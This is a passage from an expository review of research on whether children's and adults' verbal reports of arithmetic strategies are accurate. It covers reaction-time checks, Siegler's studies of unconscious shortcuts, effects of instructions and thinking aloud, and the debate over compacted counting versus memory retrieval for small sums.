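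A single cut-off is a crude way to identify a strategy, so it doesn't follow that a quarter of the reports were false. A child might count up two from 9 in less than 3.7 seconds but take longer than that to recall the answer to 8 + 7. The best cut-off also varied between groups of children, from 3,426 milliseconds for third graders to 4,047 for second graders. Wu and colleagues chose each cut-off to fit the trials they already had, so it would probably classify new trials slightly less accurately.

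On trials classed as retrieval, Wu and colleagues' low-achieving children were slower than the typically achieving children, but the two groups took about equally long to count. Response times also separated retrieval from counting less well in the low-achieving group. Wu and colleagues mainly attribute this to difficulty in retrieving facts from memory, but they also suggest that some of the children may have been counting silently on these trials. The high kappa can't rule that out, because an experimenter who saw no counting would have agreed with a child who counted silently and said "I remembered it".

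### Multiplication in Dutch schools

Researchers can also check reports against several kinds of evidence at once. In *Third graders' verbal reports of multiplication strategy use*, Reed, Stevenson and colleagues (2015) studied 106 third graders in mainstream Dutch primary schools, who solved simple multiplication problems and then described how they had done it. The researchers examined whether the reports predicted response times, accuracy, errors and strategy choices as earlier research suggested they would. For example, children who say they added fours should generally take longer than children who say they remembered the answer, and their mistakes should tend to be neighbouring multiples of four.

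Reed and colleagues also accounted for differences between problems and between children, including children's mathematical ability, verbal ability and how quickly they decode written words. Otherwise, reports could look more accurate than they are. Children who are good at mathematics tend to answer quickly and correctly. If they also often say they "just knew" the answer, reports of retrieval will be associated with quick, correct answers even when those children calculated.

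The reports were largely consistent with the expected patterns, and Reed and colleagues support using them to assess how children multiply. The combination of tests is more persuasive than a match with response times alone, because a child who inferred the strategy from the speed of the answer would have no obvious way to make the errors match as well. But the match was not complete, and the tests concern patterns over many trials, so reports on some trials could still be false. Some of the expected patterns also come from earlier studies that relied on children's reports, and matching those patterns shows only that Dutch third graders describe their strategies much as other children do.

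### Counting from five and reporting one

The clearest errors in children's reports come from studies of children who were just discovering a new strategy. In the late 1980s, Siegler and Eric Jenkins tried to record children's first use of the min strategy. They chose four- and five-year-olds who showed no sign of knowing it, gave them addition problems over many sessions, videotaped them and asked after each problem how they had solved it.

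In Siegler's early account, seven of nine children discovered the min strategy. Jones and VanLehn (1991), in *Strategy Shifts Without Impasses*, give the figure as seven of eight, over eleven weeks. As far as Siegler and Jenkins could tell, the children had been taught only the usual school method of counting out both addends and then counting them all from one. The tapes also showed no help from the experimenter, so the children seem to have invented the min strategy themselves.

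Some children realised that they were using a new, more efficient strategy. Others did not, and even said they had counted from one when they had audibly started at the larger addend. On 2 + 5, for instance, such a child would say "5, 6, 7" aloud and then, moments later, report counting from one. Siegler gives no figure for how often this happened.

These reports are hard for Ericsson and Simon to explain, since they would expect children who had only just counted aloud to describe accurately what they did. Nisbett and Wilson's account fits better, because the children had been counting from one for weeks and that was the natural answer when someone asked how they had added.

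A less dramatic explanation starts from Jones and VanLehn's report that some of the children had begun to count out the larger addend first while still starting from one. On 2 + 5, they would say "1, 2, 3, 4, 5" and then "6, 7". A child who then says only "5, 6, 7" may think of this as the same method with the tedious part left out. "I counted from one" would describe the method as the child understood it, but it would still be false about that trial.

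Response times would not have exposed the mistake. The min strategy needs fewer counts, but the children took longer than usual on the problem where they discovered it and on the problems just before. The researchers knew these reports were wrong because they had heard the counting. If the children had counted silently, the researchers would probably have recorded the strategy as counting from one and dated the discovery too late.

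### A shortcut that children used before they reported it

Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, found a problem on which a new strategy shows in the response times. On 18 + 5 − 5, a child can add 5 and then subtract it, or notice that the fives cancel and say 18. Calculating takes most second graders many seconds, while the shortcut takes hardly any time.

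In the study described in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights* (Siegler, 2006), German second graders solved problems in weekly sessions for eight weeks. Of the 39 children, 31 did not use the shortcut in the first session, and the researchers randomly divided these 31 into two groups. In four of the later sessions, one group received 20 problems that could be solved with the shortcut. The other received 10 such problems and 10 like 18 + 5 − 7, where nothing cancels.

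The researchers classified each answer using the video, the response time and the child's explanation. They counted it as the shortcut if the child answered within 4 seconds, showed no sign of calculating and said they had not added or subtracted. If the child was as quick and showed no sign of calculating but claimed to have calculated, they called it an unconscious shortcut. They counted an answer as full calculation only if it took at least 8 seconds and the child's behaviour and explanation indicated that they had added and subtracted all the numbers. The gap between 4 and 8 seconds kept many doubtful answers from being counted as either a shortcut or full calculation.

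Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they reported it. They took 12 seconds on average over the three trials before their first unconscious shortcut, and less than 3 seconds on the trial where they first used it. In the group that received only cancelling problems, children used the unconscious shortcut on 80% of the three trials just before they first reported the strategy, compared with 9% of trials over the whole experiment.

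The definitions guarantee part of this drop in time, because an answer had to come within 4 seconds to count as an unconscious shortcut, and any earlier answer that met the same conditions would have been counted as the first. But they don't explain why the drop began at 12 seconds, since children who were gradually getting quicker at adding and subtracting would have passed through 7, 6 and 5 seconds on the way. It is hard to believe that a second grader who had been taking 12 seconds suddenly did the same calculation in 3, so the claim to have calculated was very probably false, or mostly false.

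In the group given only cancelling problems, children who reported the shortcut kept using it for the rest of that session. A week later, fewer than 35% of them used it on any of the first four problems, and the others had gone back to calculating. By the end of this later session, more than 90% were using the shortcut again.

Siegler and Stern called the first uses of the shortcut unconscious because the children did not report them. The children might instead have known what they were doing but lacked the words for it. *Unconscious Insights*, an article about the experiment, rejects this explanation because 80% of the children reported the shortcut within five trials of first using it. According to Siegler and Stern's summary, that figure applies to children who received the relevant problems on every trial. These children are unlikely to have learned the vocabulary in so short a time,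 and they would hardly need any to say "it's the same number". They might still have needed a few attempts to work out how to describe the shortcut.

The content of the reports is a better argument against the idea that the children lacked the words to explain what they had done. A child who knew that they had not calculated, but couldn't explain what they had done, could have said "I don't know" or "I just knew it". These children said that they had added and subtracted. Difficulty finding words might explain a vague answer, but not a description of a calculation that didn't take place.

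The children may have begun the calculation, though. Siegler and Araya later built a computer simulation of the experiment whose only procedures are calculation and the shortcut. With practice, the shortcut interrupts the calculation earlier and earlier. If children work the same way, a child might start to add 5 to 18, notice the second 5 and answer 18. "I added" would then be an incomplete report rather than an invented one, although an answer in under 3 seconds leaves little time for adding.

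In the simulation, a strategy can also be put into words only when the number of times it has been used, multiplied by its average duration, exceeds a threshold. If the threshold were 10, a calculation lasting 12 seconds could be described after one use, while a shortcut lasting 2.5 seconds would have to be used five times. Siegler presents the simulation as an attempt to reproduce the experiment's results, so its success in reproducing the delay is not independent evidence that the children were unaware.

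The delay is also unexpected given Ericsson and Simon's view that practice makes a process harder to report, because the children could report the method only after some practice. Ericsson and Simon's theory can explain why the children did not mention the shortcut at first, since noticing that two numbers match is a kind of recognition, which in their view people cannot describe. But then the child would have had nothing to report except the 18. The claim to have added and subtracted looks more like the inference that Nisbett and Wilson describe, since an outsider who saw only the problem would probably have guessed the same.

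On balance, the evidence suggests that many of the children did not realise what they had done. In the last session, the children who had practised only on cancelling problems were also more likely to use the shortcut where it gives the wrong answer, as on 18 + 5 + 5. Some of them may have learned to say the first number whenever the other two matched, without understanding why this worked, and so would have had little insight to report. Habit is harder to rule out as an explanation for their reports, because the children answered the same question after every problem, twenty times in a session, and for most of those problems "I added and then took away" had been true.

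## Experiments that change the instructions or remove the report

Habit may have led some of Siegler and Stern's second graders to repeat an old answer. Adults may give a false answer because a researcher who keeps asking whether they counted, worked from another sum or simply remembered seems to expect to hear about all three. Besides comparing reports with response times, errors and visible counting, experimenters can reword the question or leave it out, and see whether the reports and the arithmetic change.

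Researchers can test for reactivity, the effect of reporting on performance, by comparing people who report their strategies with a group that is never asked to. If the two groups perform alike, having to report probably changed little. But it could still have made some people more careful and others hastier, with the effects offsetting each other, or led people to switch to a strategy that takes about as long.

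Rewording the instructions tests people's reports more directly. Suppose two similar groups of adults solve the same sums, but one group first hears that most adults know these answers by heart. If that group reports more retrieval, the remark must have changed either how they solved the sums or how they described what they did.

### Hinting at the answer

Mark Ashcraft had a stake in this question, because LeFevre and colleagues' work with adults' reports had cast doubt on table-like models of memory such as his. In *Telling stories*, Kirk and Ashcraft (2001) tested the method behind that work by comparing four groups of adults. One group followed LeFevre's procedure, a second heard instructions biased towards retrieval, a third heard instructions biased towards other strategies, and a fourth solved the problems without reporting. The research covered addition and multiplication.

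The reports shifted with the instructions. In *Strategy Use and Basic Arithmetic Cognition in Adults*, Metcalfe (2010) interprets Kirk and Ashcraft's work as demonstrating that adults' reports are very sensitive to bias from instructions. Metcalfe also says that Canadian university students solve up to 40% of basic additions by procedures. If the wording of instructions can change such a figure, two laboratories may get different results because they told their participants different things.

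When reports change with the instructions, the instructions may have changed how people solved the problems, in which case the reports could all be true. Or people may have solved the problems as they always do and changed only what they said. The change in reports alone doesn't show which happened, but response times can help to separate the two explanations.

The invented adults from earlier need 900 milliseconds to retrieve an answer and 1,600 to work one out. Without instructions that favour any strategy, they retrieve the answers to large problems 60% of the time. They report retrieval on 90% of trials when the instructions favour it, and on 40% when the instructions favour other strategies. The two readings predict the following average response times.

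| | Instructions favour retrieval | Instructions favour other strategies |
|---|---|---|
| **If people changed what they did** | | |
| Average of all answers | 970 ms | 1,320 ms |
| Average of answers reported as retrieval | 900 ms | 900 ms |
| Average of answers reported as procedures | 1,600 ms | 1,600 ms |
| **If people changed only what they said** | | |
| Average of all answers | 1,180 ms | 1,180 ms |
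| Average of answers reported as retrieval | 1,133 ms | 900 ms |
| Average of answers reported as procedures | 1,600 ms | 1,367 ms |

If people change the strategies they use, the two groups' overall average times differ by 350 milliseconds, but the average for each reported strategy is the same in both groups. If people change only their descriptions, the overall averages are the same, but the averages for each reported strategy differ between the groups. In the group nudged towards retrieval, a third of the reported retrievals are actually calculations, which raises the average for reported retrieval to 1,133 milliseconds. In the other group, a third of the reported calculations are actually retrievals, which lowers the average for reported calculation.

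The silent group provides a baseline. If it averages 1,180 milliseconds and the group steered towards other strategies averages 1,320, the steering has probably made people calculate more than usual. Without the silent group, a researcher could not tell whether one set of instructions had slowed people down or the other had sped them up.

Real results are unlikely to fit either half of the table exactly. Instructions may change some people's strategies and only the reports of others, and they can also affect speed in other ways. For example, someone who hears that the researcher is interested in methods may still retrieve the answer but check it before speaking. This would raise the average response time, both overall and for answers reported as retrieval, without any change of strategy. A slower overall average is therefore stronger evidence that strategies changed if the average time for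 each reported strategy stays the same.

*Group differences in adult simple arithmetic* compares trials on which people could choose their strategy with trials on which they could not. Some participants, whom the article calls perfectionists, successfully used retrieval much less often when they had a choice. They evidently knew many answers that they preferred to work out. If such people are told that the experiment is about remembering, they may well stop calculating, so a rise in their reports of retrieval could reflect a real change in strategy.

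The article also describes "not-so-good retrievers", who retrieved fewer correct answers than the others whether or not they had a choice of strategy. If biased instructions really made such people retrieve more often, they should make more mistakes, particularly on large problems, because they don't remember as many of the answers. If they reported far more retrieval but made no more mistakes than before, they were probably still calculating and calling it retrieval. Errors can therefore help when response times are ambiguous.

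### When reporting makes people more careful

Smith-Chant and LeFevre (2003), in *Doing as they are told and telling it like it is*, answered part of the challenge by examining who is affected by instructions and by having to report. They gave 64 adults single-digit multiplication problems. Everyone solved problems under instructions to be fast and under instructions to be accurate, but only half reported how they had solved them. Smith-Chant and LeFevre also grouped the adults by high, average or low arithmetic fluency, meaning how readily they calculate in general.

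Reporting did not affect the performance of people with high or average fluency. Those with low fluency answered more slowly and more accurately when they had to describe their solutions. They were also more affected than the others by whether the instructions stressed speed or accuracy, but only when they were reporting.

For most of these adults, then, comparison with the silent group showed no detectable effect of reporting. This result is not conclusive, because the groups were small. With 32 people reporting and 32 silent, three fluency levels of equal size would leave ten or eleven people per condition at each level, and a modest effect could easily be missed. The finding for the least fluent is harder to dismiss, because their times and accuracy both changed.

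An average over all participants could hide a slowdown that reporting causes in only some of them. Suppose a third of the participants slow down by 240 milliseconds when they report, and the rest don't change. The average for the whole group rises by only 80 milliseconds, which a researcher might reasonably attribute to chance. A silent group is therefore a poor safeguard if the researcher compares only overall averages, as a quick check for reactivity normally would.

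The result supports the view that asking for reports can change what people do, since merely describing the same work differently would not have made them slower or more accurate. It doesn't show that they changed strategy. An adult who is unsure of 7 × 8 may retrieve 56, hesitate because they will soon have to explain it, and check the answer by adding 7 to 49. Another may skip retrieval and add 7 to 49 from the start. Both will be slower and more often right. The researcher has no reports from the silent group to help tell these cases apart. The shape of the response time distribution might help, because Campbell and Penner-Wilger's method needs no reports, but checking an answer would presumably lengthen the tail just as calculating does.

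Either way, the people who changed were probably the ones who use procedures most, because less fluent adults are less likely to know all their tables by heart. If the prospect of reporting makes them calculate even more often, studies based on reports will overestimate how much adults calculate in daily life, even when every report is true. If the less fluent students in Campbell and Xue's study also reacted more to the need to report, the experiment itself might have produced part of the difference between the cultural groups. Smith-Chant and LeFevre's results don't suggest that such an effect would account for all of it.

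The joint effect of reporting and instructions may also explain some disagreements between laboratories. If one experimenter asks for speed and another for accuracy, and both ask for reports, their fluent participants may perform alike while their less fluent participants differ. The experimenters could then reach different conclusions about how less fluent people solve the same sums. Smith-Chant and LeFevre concluded that models of mental arithmetic need to allow for individual differences and for the situation in which people calculate.

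### Answering against a deadline

An experimenter can also change how people do arithmetic and see whether their reports change too. In 2002, Jamie Campbell and Sharon Austin gave adults simple addition problems under different time limits. People who don't have time to turn 9 + 6 into 10 + 5 have to retrieve an answer or guess, so they should report retrieval more often if they report truthfully. Participants did report more retrieval under the shorter time limit, and the increase was greatest on problems with larger numbers.

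That is where an increase should be greatest if the reports are accurate. In the invented figures used earlier, an adult normally retrieves 95% of small sums and 60% of large ones, so retrieval can rise by at most 5 percentage points on small sums and 40 on large ones. A deadline that eliminated calculation would have eight times the effect on large problems. Metcalfe lists the experiment, along with Smith-Chant and LeFevre's, among the attempts after Kirk and Ashcraft's challenge to show that reports have some validity.

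People who judge their strategy by their speed would produce the same pattern, because a deadline speeds up answers to large problems the most. Adults who have to answer at once may also assume that the experimenter expects answers from memory.

Even so, the deadline is better evidence of accurate reporting than it may seem. Kirk and Ashcraft's biased instructions would not have changed the reports of an honest person who had no reason to change strategy, so the change they found counts to some extent against the reports. A deadline forces many people to change strategy, so unchanged reports would have been a serious problem for the method. The reports did change, though they would also have changed if people had based them on speed alone.

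### Children and thinking aloud

Researchers studying children have to consider age as well as fluency. In *The validity of verbal reports in children's subtraction* (2001), Katherine Robinson studied children in Grades 1, 3 and 5, who either gave no report, described each solution afterwards, or described it while they worked. The children who gave no report provide a baseline for both kinds of report, and comparing the grades can show whether reporting affects beginners and practised children differently. For example, a first grader who solves 9 − 4 by counting down from 9 may be muttering the numbers anyway, so thinking aloud adds little, while a fifth grader who knows the answer has almost nothing to report before saying it.

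Psychologists generally cite Robinson's study in support of asking children how they subtract. John Cooney and S. F. Ladd had reported a less reassuring result in 1992, in *The influence of verbal protocol methods on children's mental computation*. The studies may both be right, because simple subtraction leaves few intermediate numbers to remember, while children doing longer calculations in their heads must remember partial results as they talk.

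Russo and colleagues found this kind of interference in the adults who added three-digit numbers. Addition was one of four tasks they chose to test Ericsson and Simon's predictions about when thinking aloud is harmless. According to their theory, people can describe the contents of short-term memory without disturbing the work if those contents are already in words and the work leaves enough of that memory free. Rearranging GORRI into a word meets these conditions, and so does choosing between two gambles, such as a .32 chance of $6.90 and a .54 chance of $4.30, which requires mental multiplication. Thinking aloud could interfere with the other two tasks. In Raven's matrices, people have to find the missing figure in a pattern and must put what they see into words. In the addition task, they must remember partial totals.

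| Task | Harmless in theory? | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent | Average time, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anagrams | Yes | No reliable change | 14.2 s | 20.4 s |
| Gambles | Yes | 20 points higher | 33.8 s | 41.2 s |
| Raven's matrices | At risk | No reliable change | 35.8 s | 38.4 s |
| Three-digit addition | At risk | 14 points lower | 14.8 s | 15.9 s |

The addition result fits the theory, but the results for the gambles and the matrices were the reverse of what it predicted. People took longer on all four tasks when they thought aloud, but the slowdown was reliable only on the two that should have been least affected. Thinking aloud also made their choices between gambles 20 points more accurate. A researcher who had relied on the theory would have skipped the silent group for the gambles and missed this improvement.

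The comparison for addition is less solid than it might seem from the 270 trials per condition, because few students were in each group. All 24 students did every task, but each did only one in silence, and that task varied between students. Six students therefore added silently and six others added aloud. Russo and colleagues allowed for individual differences in their analysis, but six people are still few to generalise from, particularly if reactivity varies with fluency, as Smith-Chant and LeFevre later found with easier problems. One or two weak calculators in the talking group could have made a large difference to the result.

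Russo and colleagues considered four possible reasons for such changes. Talking takes effort that a person might otherwise spend on the problem. People also hear themselves, which may help them remember a partial total. Describing the work gives them an occasion to improve their method. The presence of a listener may make them try harder to avoid mistakes. In mental addition, these influences can have opposite effects. Russo and colleagues cite an earlier finding that hearing one's own partial results improves simple arithmetic, yet the students in their own study did worse, presumably because the effort of talking outweighed any benefit of hearing themselves.

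Most of these influences can operate before a person has said anything. A student who expects to describe a method cannot yet benefit from hearing the description, but can try harder, reflect on the method, or hold a few details in memory to report later, which uses memory that the sum may need. Trying harder is the most natural explanation for why Smith-Chant and LeFevre's less fluent adults became slower and more accurate, as Russo's students did when they thought aloud about gambles. If that is right, expecting a question changed how the adults did the arithmetic, and stopping the clock before asking would not prevent this.

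It is hard to judge how often this happens in other research. Russo and colleagues looked at seven earlier studies designed to test whether thinking aloud affects performance, and found signs of an effect in four. In seven more, researchers had checked only incidentally, and none found an effect. The second group tended to have fewer participants and trials, and some researchers had measured only accuracy or only time. Russo and colleagues also suspected that researchers who found an effect would be less likely to pursue the work or publish it.

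### When and how to ask

When Russo's students described an addition problem afterwards with only their answer in view, they mentioned 82% fewer of the small early steps than students who thought aloud, but only 30% fewer of the later, more important ones. Students who saw the original problem instead mentioned 5.2 early steps per problem, against 3.6 for those thinking aloud. Seeing the problem restored the missing details, but it may also have led students to report steps they never took. Only three students described addition problems in each of these two conditions, so the percentages are rough. The greater loss of early steps is still plausible, because a person who adds three columns performs many similar small steps and has little reason to remember any one of them.

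Russo and colleagues therefore advise against showing people the problem again when asking how they solved it. This is sound advice for long sums but hard to apply to 9 + 6, because the person will still remember the problem and can work out a plausible way of solving it within a moment. Asking immediately helps guard against this, since the person may still remember the solution itself. It also helps that the report can be simple. For example, "I made it into ten" identifies a strategy without listing its steps.

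Thinking aloud has advantages for longer problems. *A comparison of concurrent and retrospective verbal protocol analysis* (2000), a study of decision making, favours it over later description because it yielded more statements and more insight into the intermediate steps. But the number of statements is a doubtful measure of quality, since Russo's students said most about addition when they were probably solving the problem again. A longer report may include more of the process or more invention, and counting statements can't show which. Thinking aloud is also more likely than later description to disturb the work.

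Experimenters can influence which problems thinking aloud causes. Russo and colleagues regard a disrupted calculation as the worst outcome, an incomplete report as less serious and a slower answer as usually harmless. They suggest telling people to prioritize working naturally over speed and completeness, training them beforehand to think aloud, and prompting them as little as possible when they fall silent. Their ranking of these problems suits tasks that take half a minute. In simple arithmetic, where researchers compare strategies whose response times differ by a few hundred milliseconds, slower answers can be as damaging as incomplete reports.

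The wording of the instructions needs as much care as the timing. Given Kirk and Ashcraft's results, it is risky to tell participants what people usually do, or to sound more interested in one strategy than another. Neutral wording is difficult to achieve, because even asking "How did you get that?" after every problem suggests that there is something to tell. Giving participants a list of possible strategies influences them further, because it supplies words for their answers and implies which answers are respectable. Researchers can look for this influence by giving two groups different but equally reasonable instructions and comparing the percentages reporting each strategy. Agreement would not prove the reports true, but a large disagreement would be a reason not to treat either group's percentages as a fact about how adults add.

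Verbal reports are safest on problems that people solve slowly enough to notice what they are doing and easily enough to talk about it. A sum with several partial totals gives people plenty to report, but reporting may disrupt their work. Disruption is less likely on a sum that takes a second, though people may notice too little to describe. Which problems are suitable depends on the person, and adults with low fluency may take some of the steps they report only because they have to give a report.

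## The dispute over fast counting that is reported as memory retrieval

When a researcher asks adults how they solved 3 + 2, they say they remembered the answer, and their lips and fingers do not visibly move. Yet they take slightly longer to solve 3 + 2 than 2 + 1, and longer still to solve 3 + 4. If they simply recall each answer, it is not obvious why larger numbers should take longer, especially in sums they have solved thousands of times.

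Some psychologists think that adults who report remembering the answer to a sum are still counting. In their view, years of practice have turned the childhood procedure into "compacted counting", which is so fast and automatic that people notice only the answer and take it for a memory. Others think that the adults' reports are correct and that memory itself is slower for larger sums.

### Twenty milliseconds a step

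In 1972 Groen and Parkman found that adults' response times for addition rose by only about 20 milliseconds for each unit of the smaller addend. Adults count silently at about one number every 150 milliseconds, so it seemed that they could not be counting every time. Barrouillet and Thevenot (2013), in *On the problem-size effect in small additions*, reopened the question with data from an earlier study of working memory. In that study, 92 students at a French university added pairs of digits from 1 to 4, answering each of the 16 possible problems aloud six times.

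Apart from ties such as 3 + 3, response times rose by 20 milliseconds for each unit of the total, from about 675 milliseconds for 1 + 2 and 2 + 1 to 768 for 2 + 4. The total predicted the times better (a correlation of .89) than the smaller addend did (.67), which counts against Groen and Parkman's idea that people occasionally use the min strategy. When the same students read digits aloud, their times rose by only 2 milliseconds per unit, so the larger answers were not just slower to say.

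Psychologists who favour retrieval often point out that people practise small sums more. Barrouillet and Thevenot doubt that practice could affect response times so much. People take only some 15 milliseconds longer to recognise a word that occurs about 60 times per million words than one that occurs about 3,000 times, whereas 2 + 4 took 95 milliseconds longer than 2 + 1. The comparison is loose, because recognising a word is a different task from producing a sum, but it does mean that supporters of retrieval need to show that practice matters so much more in arithmetic.

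People cannot say numbers under their breath at 20 milliseconds each, so Barrouillet and Thevenot propose that they instead scan along a sequence they know well, either the number words or a mental number line. For 3 + 2, they move to 3, take two more steps and arrive at 5. An estimate from memory research suggests that people can run through a newly learned list of words at about 40 milliseconds per item, so 20 milliseconds is conceivable for a sequence they have known since early childhood. People can also attend to about four items at once, so with such small numbers the steps might fit into a single act of attention, too brief for people to notice each step. Barrouillet and Thevenot call the proposal speculative.

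Of the 91 students in the analysis, 15 showed no appreciable effect of either number's size on their response times, and they were the fastest, averaging 629 milliseconds. Another 44 slowed as either number increased and averaged 761 milliseconds. Barrouillet and Thevenot think the first group retrieved the answers from memory. If they are right, two adults could both say "I remembered it" about 3 + 2 and only one of them be correct. But the study collected no strategy reports, so some of the slower students might have counted in the ordinary way and said so if asked.

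### Times for sums that people say they remember

In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) gave 90 students in Geneva all 81 sums from 1 + 1 to 9 + 9, six times each. A week later the students solved every sum once more and said how they had done it. The researchers kept the reports out of the timed session because Kirk and Ashcraft's work had made them worry that asking students about their strategies would change the strategies they used.

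The main analysis covers 51 students who reported retrieving every non-tie sum with both numbers from 1 to 4, and at least 90% of all sums up to 10. They were faster on these small sums than the other students (860 milliseconds against 966). Their times rose with the total, but only for some sums, even though people who answer quickly and say that they remembered are usually classed as retrieving.

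| Sums reported as retrieved | Example | Rise per unit of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Both numbers from 1 to 4, no ties | 3 + 2 | 47 ms |
| Ties up to 5 + 5 | 4 + 4 | 8 ms |
| 1 added to a number above 4 | 6 + 1 | 7 ms |
| Other sums up to 10 | 2 + 6 | None |

Response times rise most steeply among the sums that children learn first and practise most. This is hard to explain if larger sums are slower because people have practised them less or made more mistakes while learning them, since either theory would predict at least as steep a rise among the larger sums. Occasional slow counting doesn't explain it either. If retrieval sometimes failed on 3 + 2, it should also fail on 3 + 6, and the times for the sums in the last row should rise too.

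Students with better working memory were faster on all four kinds of sum, but working memory affected how steeply the times rose only for the sums in the first row. On those sums, times rose by 29 milliseconds per unit for the third of these students with the best working memory and by 70 for the third with the poorest. Uittenhove and colleagues see this as a sign of a process with several steps, because a small disadvantage on each step would add up as the number of steps increases.

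The two studies differ in the details, however. Response times rose more than twice as steeply in Geneva as in France. In the French study, the first number hardly affected students with good working memory (3 milliseconds per unit), and Barrouillet and Thevenot suggested that such people can jump straight to that number. In Geneva, the corresponding students slowed about equally with both numbers. Different participants and a different mix of sums may explain these differences, but the speed and starting point of the supposed count remain uncertain.

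Uittenhove and colleagues describe how the count might work. To solve 3 + 2, a person first represents the 3 as three separate tokens, which an automatic step labels "1", "2" and "3" in turn. Two new tokens then replace them, and the same step labels these "4" and "5". The process stops when no tokens remain, giving the answer 5. Attention holds only about four tokens at once, so the process can handle 4 + 3, by representing one number after the other, but not 2 + 6, for which people have to retrieve the answer.

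The proposed explanation for why people would not notice this fast counting is based on Soar, Allen Newell's general theory of thinking. In Soar, automatic steps lasting tens of milliseconds each form a cycle lasting hundreds of milliseconds. The cycle finishes without any decision by the person, who becomes aware only of the result. A well-known memory experiment may be an example. People see a few digits and then judge whether another digit was among them. Each extra digit in the set adds about 40 milliseconds to their response time, as though they were checking the digits one by one, but they aren't aware of doing so.

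Ericsson and Simon would also expect people to have no access to a procedure this well practised. The researchers had told the students that retrieval meant remembering "the answer that comes spontaneously to your mind". An answer produced by compacted counting would come to mind in the same way, so students who used it could hardly have given a better report than "retrieval", even though they had in fact counted.

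### Showing the plus sign early

In 2012, Michel Fayol and Catherine Thevenot revived the idea of fast procedures with a different kind of evidence. They showed people the operation sign 150 milliseconds before the two numbers. Someone who sees only a plus sign cannot yet retrieve the answer to 3 + 2 from memory, but might be able to prepare a procedure that works for any addition. Seeing the sign early should therefore help people who calculate but not people who retrieve.

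In Fayol and Thevenot's first experiment, engineering students were 40 to 60 milliseconds faster on addition and subtraction when the sign came early, but no faster on multiplication, which most people learn as a table. In the second experiment, the early sign sped up non-tie additions, both small and large, by about 30 milliseconds, but had no reliable effect on addition ties or multiplication. Fayol and Thevenot concluded that people retrieve the answers to ties and calculate the answers to other additions.

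The result for ties is weak. The early sign saved 29 milliseconds on them, about the same as on the other additions, but this saving was not statistically significant. Chen and Campbell (2017) describe their own version of the experiment, with 144 Chinese and Canadian adults, in *"Compacted" procedures for adults' simple addition*, a critical review of this research. The early sign helped with multiplication as much as with addition, and it saved a reliable 26 milliseconds on addition ties. If people retrieve ties and products from memory, as Fayol and Thevenot assumed, then an early sign helps retrieval too. It may do so just by saving people the time of reading the sign later.

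The experiments that showed the arithmetic sign early also don't fit well with those on very small sums. In Fayol and Thevenot's second experiment, the effect appeared only among people who did well on an arithmetic test, whereas the rise in response times for very small sums is steepest in slower people. Showing the sign early also helped on sums above 10, where the mechanism proposed by Uittenhove and colleagues can't operate.

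The same difficulty affects a 2016 finding by Mathieu and colleagues. Adults added faster when the second number appeared on the right of the screen and subtracted faster when it appeared on the left, as if their attention were moving along a number line. But this happened with large sums as well as small ones, and the researchers acknowledged that it does not show whether people calculate answers or retrieve them.

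### Why memory might be slower for larger sums

Chen and Campbell's most important argument is that retrieval can produce the same rise in times. In a model that Campbell published in 1995, a sum activates many stored facts at once, and these inhibit one another until one of them is strong enough to become the answer. Facts compete more strongly if they share a number with the problem, as 3 + 5 does with 3 + 4, or if their answers are similar in size. For a smaller number S and a larger number L, the model calculates similarity as

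similarity = log [L / (L − S)]

2 and 3: log 3 = 0.48  
8 and 9: log 9 = 0.95

By this measure, 8 and 9 are twice as similar as 2 and 3, although both pairs differ by one. The wrong answers that compete with a larger sum are therefore more similar to it, so retrieving the correct answer takes longer.

Chen and Campbell extended the original interference model to sums containing 1 and ran it without any special treatment for very small sums. The number of cycles the model needed correlated .964 with the average times of Uittenhove and colleagues' 51 students on the 12 non-tie sums in question. Compacted counting predicts that times rise with the total of the two numbers, and that total correlates .945 with the same times. The nearly straight line therefore proves neither counting nor interference. Almost any theory in which larger sums take longer will fit 12 averages that rise this steadily.

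Counting theories make one prediction that is easier to test. The sums 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 should take equally long because both need five steps. The students took 795 milliseconds for 1 + 4 and 843 for 2 + 3, a difference of about one step. More generally, sums containing 1 were 51 milliseconds faster than the other very small sums after allowing for their totals. Chen and Campbell had only published averages and took part of the calculation from the full group of 90, so their significance test comparing 1 + 4 with 2 + 3 is approximate. Campbell's model didn't reproduce the advantage for sums containing 1 either. Chen and Campbell suggest treating these sums as a separate category in memory, as the model already does with ties and sums to 10. Uittenhove and colleagues could similarly explain the advantage by supposing that people add 1 by naming the next number, but they had proposed this rule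 only for numbers above 4.

It is also odd that the proposed process counts through both numbers. Most children replace that procedure with the min strategy, and one would expect the later, more efficient method to become automatic.

Chen and Campbell also object that the students reported their strategies only after a week's delay. By then they had solved every sum six times, and someone who began by working out 4 + 3 might have learned the answer and so reported retrieving it. If so, the "retrieval" times would include some deliberate calculation. They note that the 51 students averaged 821 milliseconds on the very small sums, compared with 729 milliseconds for 100 Canadians who had solved each sum only twice.

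The published averages allow a rough estimate of how much calculation this explanation requires. The 51 students took 720 milliseconds for 2 + 1, and 912 for 3 + 4 and 4 + 3. They averaged 1,048 on the small sums they reported calculating. If retrieval always took 720 milliseconds and calculation 1,048, they would have had to calculate 3 + 4 on nearly 60% of trials to reach the average of 912. If calculation took 1,407 milliseconds, their average for reported calculation over all 81 sums, they would have had to calculate on 28%. Both percentages are high for people who, a week later, reported no calculation on these sums. Some hidden calculation is likely, but it probably explains only part of the rise in response time, and a defender of retrieval has to explain the rest by interference or something like it.

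### The sums of 9 and 10

Under the compacted counting model, the process must change when either number in a sum exceeds 4, but Chen and Campbell deny that the response times show such a change. They left out ties and sums containing 1, plotted the times against the total, and found that the times rose in a straight line from 5 to 8, by 45 milliseconds per unit. Sums such as 2 + 5 and 2 + 6 lie on this line although they contain a number above 4. The times then drop for totals of 9 and 10. Chen and Campbell attribute this to people knowing the pairs that make 10 especially well, and suggest that sums to 9 may benefit from being close to those pairs.

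In their reply, *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?* (2020), Thevenot and Barrouillet object that Chen and Campbell reached some of their conclusions by leaving out problems that any fair test of the theory must include. They also reject Campbell's model as an explanation of their data.

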